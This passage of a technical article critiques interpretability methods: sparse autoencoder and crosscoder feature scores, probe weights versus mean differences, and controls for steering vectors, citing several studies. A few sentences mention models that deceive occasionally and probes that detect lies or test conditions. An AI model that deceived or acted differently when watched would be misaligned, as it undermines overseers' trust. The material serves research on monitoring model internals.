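The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary resemble weakly expressed genes, because each is inactive on most tokens. Suppose 10,000 features have nothing to do with the classes, and each is active exactly three times in a dataset with equal numbers of tokens from each class. If these activations are independent, all three fall in the same class a quarter of the time. About 2,500 features would then seem exclusive to one class, with an infinite ratio.

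Shrinkage also works well for this problem. For example, one feature might be active 3 times in one class and never in the other, while a second feature is active 300 times in one class and 150 in the other. After adding 0.5 to each count, their base-2 log ratios are 2.81 and 1.00, with standard errors of about 2.18 and 0.14. With $\tau = 1$, the formula reduces the log ratios to 0.49 and 0.98. Realistic standard errors would be larger because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

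A rare feature may still matter. A model might deceive in a particular way only occasionally, and shrinkage would rank the feature for that behavior low simply because there is little data on it. Researchers can often get more data by writing more prompts of the kind that activate the feature.

It also helps to report how often a feature is active and how strongly it activates as separate numbers. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of tokens in one class with a strength of 10, and on 1% of tokens in the other with a strength of 20. It averages 0.2 in both classes, so the mean difference is zero, even though its frequency and strength each differ by a factor of two.

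### Features that seemed unique to the chat model

Ratios can also mislead when researchers compare two models. Developers fine-tune a base model to produce a chat model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models together. Each feature $j$ has a single activity $f_j$ for a given input but two directions, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two models' activations:

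$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

If only the chat model has a feature, its base direction should have a length near zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore used the relative lengths to identify features that are new in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether this works. The score is

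$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right) .$$

The score is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. A feature counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. In a crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 of 73,728 features met this threshold.

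Minder and colleagues noticed that the training method could create such features. The method adds an L1 penalty to keep most features inactive. For each feature, the penalty is the feature's activity times the sum of its two lengths. This penalty can cause two errors.

The first error is called Complete Shrinkage. Suppose that, without the L1 penalty, a feature's best lengths would be 1 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model. In a simplified calculation, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from each length but stops at zero. The lengths become 0.6 and 0, and the score rises from 0.85 to 1. Because the penalty moves each length toward zero, it can turn a moderate ratio into an infinite one, whereas shrinkage in DESeq2 moves the log ratio toward zero and makes the two groups look more alike.

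The second error, Latent Decoupling, splits a shared concept into two features. A shared feature with an activity of 1 and two directions, each of length 1, has a penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same directions and activity also have a total penalty of 2, and together they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training method therefore does not favor the shared feature.

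To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2 .$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also apply the check separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A feature lost through Complete Shrinkage appears in the part it misses, while a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction because other features have taken its place.

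The table shows how many supposedly unique features were false, meaning that their ratio exceeded 0.6. It also includes an alternative training method, BatchTopK.

| Fine-tuned model | False features with the L1 penalty | False features with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
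| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK has no penalty on length, which removes the pressure that causes Complete Shrinkage. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of inputs, an average of 100 per input for Gemma. This limit also discourages Latent Decoupling, because two separate features take up two of the available places, while a shared feature takes up one.

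In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no errors only because it found no unique features. The cutoff of 0.9 also excludes some good candidates. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring features in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 BatchTopK features met a strict Latent Scaling threshold of 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version. Only 134 BatchTopK features scored at least 0.9, so the cutoff missed at least 167 of the 301.

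Minder and colleagues then tested whether the scores identify features that affect the chat model's behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far this closed the gap between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of replies, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead gave results nearly as good as BatchTopK's. The L1 dictionary therefore contained useful features, but ranking by the ratio of lengths had not identified them.

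Even a reliable score doesn't show that fine-tuning created a concept. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. The crosscoder's dictionary is also incomplete. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together.

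## Is the direction that separates the classes the one the model uses?

The model may not use the direction that separates the classes. A direction can separate them almost perfectly even if nothing in the later layers depends on it. Biologists face the same difficulty when they rank genes by how much their expression differs between diseased and healthy tissue. A gene near the top of the list may drive the disease, respond to it, or differ because something else affects both.

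### Cause or consequence?

In *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021) estimated how much each of these explanations contributes. They used Mendelian randomization, which relies on people inheriting their genetic variants before they develop any disease, so the disease can't have changed the variants.

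To test whether a trait such as body mass index (BMI) affects a gene, they took variants associated with BMI and checked whether the same variants also changed the gene's expression. If variant $j$ changes the trait by $\beta_j$ standard deviations and the expression by $\gamma_j$, the estimated effect of the trait on the gene is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j}{\sum_j \beta_j^2} .$$

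A single variant that raises BMI by 0.1 and expression by 0.02 would give an estimate of 0.2. To test the opposite direction, the researchers checked whether variants near a gene that alter its expression also changed the trait. Both tests assume that the variants affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

Porcu and colleagues then compared these estimates with the ordinary correlations between traits and gene expression in the blood of about 2,100 people. The table breaks down the correlation for genes whose expression correlates with the trait.

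| Trait | Confounders | Trait affects expression | Expression affects trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Triglycerides | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| HDL cholesterol | 94% | 6% | about 0% |

Despite the paper's title, confounders explain most of the correlation, and consequences of the trait explain nearly all the rest. The share attributed to confounders is whatever the genetic estimates don't account for, so it includes anything those estimates miss. Porcu and colleagues suggest age and sex as partial explanations, but they had already adjusted for both, so other factors probably contribute.

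The zeros in the last column are averages over many genes, most of which have tiny individual effects, so they don't rule out effects of genes on these traits. The data also come mainly from blood, although many diseases act in other tissues. For example, the method found that HDL cholesterol raises the expression of the gene ABCA1 but detected no effect of ABCA1 on HDL, even though an earlier genetic study had linked variation in ABCA1 to HDL levels. Still, the results show that a ranked list of expression differences is a poor guide to causes. A gene that responds to a disease can be a useful biomarker, but returning its expression to normal may not help the patient.

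Like a biomarker, a direction in a language model can track a property without affecting the output. Suppose a layer computes whether a statement is true and adds (1, 3) to the activation if it is, while later layers depend only on the first coordinate. The mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 3), and most of its length comes from the second coordinate. A probe on that coordinate could separate true statements from false ones perfectly, but adding 3 to it would leave the output unchanged.

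Text that the model has already written can also affect its activations. After the model states something false, its activations at later tokens reflect that statement, whatever led the model to write it. A direction computed from activations averaged over whole replies may therefore detect lies well even if it played no part in producing them.

### Filters and patterns

Even when a probe detects a concept well, its weights may not show where the concept is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first measures a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor picks up none of that signal.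 A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, and in this example it is (1, 0). For a two-class label, the pattern is the mean difference.

The filter that separates two classes best, if both have normal distributions with the same covariance, is the Fisher discriminant:

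$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary and co-vary among examples of the same class. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0), each coordinate has a variance of 1 within the classes, and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8. Then

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

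The best probe puts substantial weight on the second coordinate, even though that coordinate has the same average in both classes. It helps because it predicts much of the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is 2 above its average, the first is probably about 1.6 too high, and the probe subtracts that amount. The subtraction cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

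Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the activations recovers the pattern. Here, multiplying (1, −0.8) by $\Sigma$ gives (0.36, 0), which again points along the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance over both classes together, which gives the same direction.

In language models, a probe's weights (its filter) can point in a very different direction from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, but this agreement provides no evidence about what the models use. It is close to a mathematical identity, since Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern and the mean difference are exactly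 proportional for a probe fitted by least squares.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* argues that the pattern is the better choice for specifying a concept. On Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which bird type correlates with background, results improved steadily as the study moved from the filter to the pattern. This need not happen on every dataset, because a filter can reduce the influence of a confounder that varies widely within the classes, whereas the mean difference keeps it in full.

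A pattern shows where a concept appears in the activations, but later layers may depend on only part of it. They may also combine coordinates as a filter does, because cancelling noise helps a model just as it helps a classifier. Suppose a later neuron has weights (1, −0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the neuron's input by 1, while a step of the same length along the Fisher discriminant raises it by 1.28. If the neuron's weights are (1, 0) instead, the step along the Fisher discriminant raises its input by only 0.78. The activations are the same for both sets of weights, so researchers have to intervene to find out which direction has more effect.

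### From the best probe to the mean difference

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two ends. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the main concepts. The directions follow

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how much the correlations within the classes matter. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (1, −0.8/(1 + *λ*)).

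| *λ* | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

In a real model, the covariance matrix has thousands of rows, and researchers estimate it from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse. They therefore need a positive $\lambda$, and the best probe uses a moderate value. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

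A strong push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so they compared directions at equal side effects. They adjusted the strength of each push until every direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how far steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the odds of positive and negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

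The best probes had $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$ and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, and the best steering direction was nearer the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In the one exception, an early layer of Llama, the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent.

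The mean difference itself doesn't always steer best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect. Part of this advantage arose because the probe used whole reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words. The next table shows the steering effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, as a multiple of the mean difference's effect, with the original texts and with matched ones.

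| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In most rows, this direction is at or near the best probe and steers much less than the mean difference. (With matched sentiment texts in Llama, the best probe was at $32\tau$, so 0.22 understates how well it would steer.) Gemma's 1.30 shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. When the matched version removed an instruction to answer carefully, the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

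The gap was also small for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly. In Qwen and Gemma, steering along the probe produced about as many "I don't know" replies as steering along the mean difference.

To explain why the best probe steers weakly, Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the component of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Directions near the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to make up for the low cosines. The prediction reproduced the shape of the steering curve in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but it underestimated the effect of some directions, especially in Gemma, so other components must also affect behaviour.

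The clearest case of a direction that steers the model but barely separates the classes also comes from Gemma. Its mean difference had an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, yet adding it shifted the model's answers as intended for both. According to Sadeghi and Becker, much of this vector's length neither separates the classes nor changes the behaviour. That extra length hurts a probe, as the earlier coordinate with a huge natural scale did. It may do less harm in steering, because a researcher can add more of the vector until the useful part is large enough.

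The difference between filters and patterns also matters when researchers transfer directions between models. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 would make the mean difference there ten times larger, but a probe would need only a tenth of the weight there to give the same score. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between Gemma, Llama and Qwen on neutral text. When they treated Gemma's mean difference as a displacement and mapped it forward into the other two models, it steered them 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. When they transferred the same vector by the rule for probes, it did not steer them at all.

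### Why accurate probes can rely on unused directions

The Fisher discriminant can, for good reason, put weight on coordinates whose averages don't differ. But a probe can also put weight on a direction because of a correlation that arose by chance or that the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using probes that predict a number instead of a class. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises only the prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

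They first rewrote the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, so the calculation splits into a separate problem for each component. With $n$ examples, the weight on a component $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n} ,$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the component's variance and $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is its covariance with the target $f$. If a component is unrelated to the target, random sampling still produces a covariance of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$. Without a penalty, the weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the component's standard deviation shrinks.

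The table works this out for 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Component that predicts the target | Unrelated component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | about 0.0001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | about 1.1 |
| Weight with *λ* = 10,000 | 0.19 | about 0.0001 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated component has more than four times the weight of the useful one. It hardly affects the predictions, because multiplying its tiny variation by 1.1 changes the score by only about 0.01. But someone who normalised the probe's weights and used them for steering would push mostly along the unrelated component.

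Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They gave the model a prompt such as a name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded the probabilities it gave each possible next digit, which indicates the decade. To test a direction, they replaced the component along that direction in the activation for one person with the component from the activation for another. If the model uses that direction to predict birth year, its prediction should move toward the second person's decade.

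As a reference, they trained a direction by gradient descent to make these swaps succeed. This method is called distributed alignment search.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after swaps | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

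The least-squares probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but its error after swaps was the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression roughly halved that error. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best swaps, which favours ridge regression somewhat. But they fitted every candidate probe only to predict birth years, so it is informative that one of them came so close to the reference.

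Testing on new people would have revealed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28.

In their second test, held-out data did not reveal the problem. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states, and probed it for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, yet interventions along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect. Even when they fitted this probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling error, 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Variation that small may be little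 more than rounding error, but the component still carried information about the target that the network did not use.

High variance doesn't make a direction important either. In Llama, the ridge probe put little weight on the largest principal component, even though that component's variance was about 6,700 times that of the probe's direction. As the penalty increases, the direction of the ridge weights approaches that of the covariance between each coordinate and the target. For a two-class label, that covariance is proportional to the mean difference, so varying the penalty gives the same range of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested. In the birth-year experiment, swaps became less accurate again when the penalty was too large, so an intermediate direction worked best, as it sometimes did for sentiment.

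The theory shows only that least squares can emphasise directions the model doesn't use. It doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the used ones, and it doesn't cover logistic regression, which most concept probes use. Still, the experiments support choosing a probe's penalty by the effect of interventions when the researcher wants a direction that influences the output.

### The case for the mean difference

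The mean difference needs no penalty or covariance estimate, and it performs well in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AXBENCH* tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

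| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

These results support using the mean difference as a detector that takes little compute, and choosing it over a probe's weights for steering. They don't show that the mean difference finds the direction the model uses. A direction trained partly on the model's output steered more than twice as well, and asking the model for the concept worked better than any of the vectors.

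The detection scores are also weak evidence about internal representations, because counting words was nearly as accurate. The training classes also differed in author, since GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. The evaluation included some harder negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in another sense, so a probe couldn't get a perfect score just by recognising the author.

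The mean difference matched the probe here but did much worse in Sadeghi and Becker's study. The concepts may explain part of the gap, since a particular word often reveals an AxBench concept, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the question. The models also differ, and Gemma 3 gave by far the worst mean-difference probes in the later study.

Nora Belrose gave a theoretical argument for steering with the mean difference in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research group. It concerns a researcher who doesn't know which direction the model uses and wants to avoid pushing it the wrong way. The argument makes three assumptions:

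1. The model's own version of the concept is a linear score, $\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + \alpha$, with unknown $\beta$ and $\alpha$.
2. This score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. The measure of error must be convex, and it must never increase when the score moves toward the correct label.
3. The researcher steers by adding a vector of fixed length to the activation.

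We first prove that $\beta \cdot d$ is positive. Suppose it isn't. Then the average score is no higher in the positive class than in the negative one. Because the error is convex, replacing every score in a class with the class average can't increase the expected error. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since this moves each class average toward the correct label or leaves it unchanged. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the second assumption.

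Adding the mean difference therefore always raises the model's score for the concept. No other direction has this guarantee, so the mean difference is the best choice in the worst case. For example, if $d$ is (1, 0), the unknown $\beta$ could be proportional to (1, 5). Steering along (1, −0.8) would then change the score by a positive multiple of 1 − 4 = −3, lowering it, whereas steering along (1, 0) would raise it.

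The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. If the first coordinate of $\beta$ is positive but very small, steering along (1, 0) would have almost no effect. A researcher with evidence about what the later layers use may find a much stronger direction, as in AxBench. The first assumption may also fail, because later layers are nonlinear and the model may not reduce the concept to a single linear score.

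If an edit meant to remove a concept makes the two class averages equal, no linear score can predict the labels better than a constant, as measured by a convex loss such as cross-entropy. Later layers could still distinguish the classes if their activations differed in another way, such as in spread.

Belrose's argument allows for imperfect labels, since the model's concept only has to predict them better than a constant guess. But the same proof applies to every linear score that meets this condition, including one for a confounder. In the earlier example of multiple-choice tests and ordinary chats, adding the mean difference raises the model's score for multiple-choice format along with any score for being tested. The researcher can't tell from the argument which of the two changed the model's behaviour.

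## If steering along the difference works, has the mechanism been found?

Successful steering shows that adding the vector changes the output, but this isn't enough to identify the mechanism. It does show that the later layers respond to the vector, which a correlation can't show. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly describes reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

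Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally moves its activations this way when it produces the behaviour, or that the change affects the output through the named concept. Suppose a model's score for answering "yes" is $a + b$, where $a$ reflects its assessment that the statement is true and $b$ is a general tendency to agree. Raising $b$ by 3 produces the same number of "yes" answers as raising $a$ by 3. If every test statement is true, both changes look like gains in accuracy.

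In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that steering identifies a way to control the model, and that more evidence is needed to call the vector a variable in the model's own computation. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

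### A model that never answered "contradiction"

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a case in which steering seemed to work perfectly. In the task, a model must decide whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the main model in the study, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

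Twelve of the 18 models in the study recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those twelve also failed on more than 90% of the entailments, so their problem wasn't limited to contradictions.

To correct Llama, Yuan and Vlachos took its average activation on successes at layer 13 of 16 and subtracted its average on failures. According to their appendix, each group held 100 contradiction items, and the successes were few-shot items, which normally means that the prompt included worked examples. Every success therefore ended in the answer "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so

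$$\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} = \mu_{\text{says contradiction}} - \mu_{\text{says entailment}} .$$

They call this the label-outcome confound. (Elsewhere the paper describes the successes as mostly entailment items and the failures as mostly contradiction items. Both groups would then end in "entailment", and the explanation would fail.)

Adding the vector only on contradiction items raised accuracy on those items to 100%. The researchers report the same recovery in three other models. But a program that always printed "contradiction" would also score 100% on those items, and it wouldn't affect accuracy on the other items because it wouldn't be run on them.

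Their test, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector where the model already succeeds:

1. Find rules on which the model is at least 95% accurate without steering.
2. Add the vector on every item that uses those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and check whether the new errors share one label.

Steering with the vector reduced Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false contradictions. The result varied by less than one percentage point over five samples. A vector that improved the model's reasoning should have done little damage on these items. A vector from the first principal component reduced accuracy almost as much, to 44.2%.

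This rules out a repair and shows that the vector pushes the model toward one label, but the test alone can't show where the push acts. If the model had an internal judgement that two statements conflict, raising that judgement on every item would also produce false contradictions. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, so a further experiment added the vector at each stage separately. Adding it only at the label restored all the failing items, and adding it only during the reasoning restored none. The vector therefore acts when the model produces the label, although the model could also be forming its judgement at that point.

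### How much do the other controls add?

Yuan and Vlachos ran four more controls, which vary in how much they show.

The first compares the vector with a direct change to the output. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Yuan and Vlachos added a constant of 3 to the logit of the target label. On three other reasoning tests, this produced exactly the same accuracy as steering.

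| Test | Llama before | With the vector | With the direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (spatial relations) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The first two columns add up to 100% in every row because Llama answered "entailment" to every question before steering and "contradiction" to every question afterwards. On CLUTRR, every answer changed but the accuracy stayed the same. Any two interventions strong enough to force one answer would match like this, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the vector works inside the model.

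For the second control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels before computing the vector. The shuffled vector also changed the answer on every failing item to "contradiction", while random and perpendicular vectors of the same length had no effect. They conclude that the shuffled vector was still aligned with the label direction.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show how that can happen. Their shuffled vectors, like Noël's control directions, average the pairs' differences $d_i$ after giving each a random sign. The average gets shorter as the number of pairs grows, but researchers then rescale it, which undoes the shortening. If $u$ is the unit vector along the real mean difference, the cosine between the shuffled and real vectors has a standard deviation of about

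$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)} ,$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. If every difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along $u$, then $A$ is 0.6 for 20 pairs and for 20,000. In an experiment on sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, $A$ was 0.606, and 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one.

About as many shuffled vectors point the opposite way, so a single shuffle that happens to restore the answers is weak evidence. Many shuffles would show how the effect varies with alignment. (Alignment of this kind may also have raised the scores of Noël's controls, since those scores counted separation in either direction.)

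The third control transferred Llama's vector to Qwen 3.5 9B through a linear map, which raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map had no effect. The two models may well represent the labels similarly, but Sadeghi and Becker's vectors for truthfulness and sentiment also transferred between models, so a successful transfer doesn't distinguish a label push from other explanations.

In the fourth control, steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9% and turned 3,465 correct answers into errors. This fits the idea that the vector works best close to the output. The difference in side effects is weaker evidence, because the late-layer vector avoided them only when Yuan and Vlachos did not apply it to the other items.

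A more direct check would compare the vector with the output weights for the two labels. Yuan and Vlachos leave this for later work, although Llama's weights are public. The text and the table of steering strengths are also inconsistent about weaker steering, so a lower strength might have done less damage.

The detailed result comes from one model with a billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 9B was 45.2% accurate on the rules for the transfer test, below the 95% threshold. Steering it with its own vector raised its accuracy to 74.2% by pushing answers toward "entailment". That effect is hard to reconcile with its reported 100% recovery on contradictions.

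### Finding where a decision happens without being able to change it

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies a decision that a model makes at a single token. In a long calculation, a model sometimes writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one such error.

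To locate the decision, they decoded each layer's activation as if it were the last one and measured how far the written sign led the other. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of the clear errors, depending on the model and task. They then subtracted a direction for the minus sign at the late layers that contributed most to the lead. The table gives the results for determinants at the strongest dose.

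| Model | Errors that peak late | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Minus signs changed in correct solutions | Plus signs changed in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Phi-4 has the most consistent location but hardly responds to steering. On a second task, integration by parts, all its clear errors peaked late, but steering changed only 4 of 108 minus signs in its wrong solutions, compared with 21 of 26 in Llama's. Steering along random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 cases across all models and both tasks, so a general disturbance can't explain the successes.

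The last two columns indicate what the direction represents. In Llama, subtracting it removed nearly all the correct minus signs but no correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "mistake", and a developer who used it to correct errors would create many new ones. In Mistral, the direction isn't specific to minus signs.

One possible reason for Phi-4's resistance is the size of its lead. On determinant errors, the median lead was 17.8 logits, which corresponds to odds of more than 50 million to one for the written sign over the other. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest redundancy, since about 15 late layers contribute to the lead. But replacing the outputs of the 15 largest contributors with their averages reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits, so most of it remains unexplained.

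They also suggest that layers that always push toward minus are easier to override than layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead, but their results fit this poorly. Llama has the clearest strengthening layer and was the most steerable model on integration by parts. Qwen has the clearest fixed push toward minus and was less steerable than every model except Phi-4 on both tasks.

The measure of location was also coarse. The last quarter of an 80-layer model contains 20 layers, and most of the models peaked there even on simple subtractions that they got right. Because the measure gives similar values for most models, it can't predict which ones will be hard to steer. Still, Agarwal and colleagues had registered the prediction that Phi-4 would be hard to steer before they scored the held-out data, and 23 of their 29 registered predictions held. They scored only the sign, by replaying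 each solution up to that point, so a changed sign doesn't mean the model went on to reach the right answer.

### Reaching the answer by an unusual route

An intervention can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first value doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes from the third.

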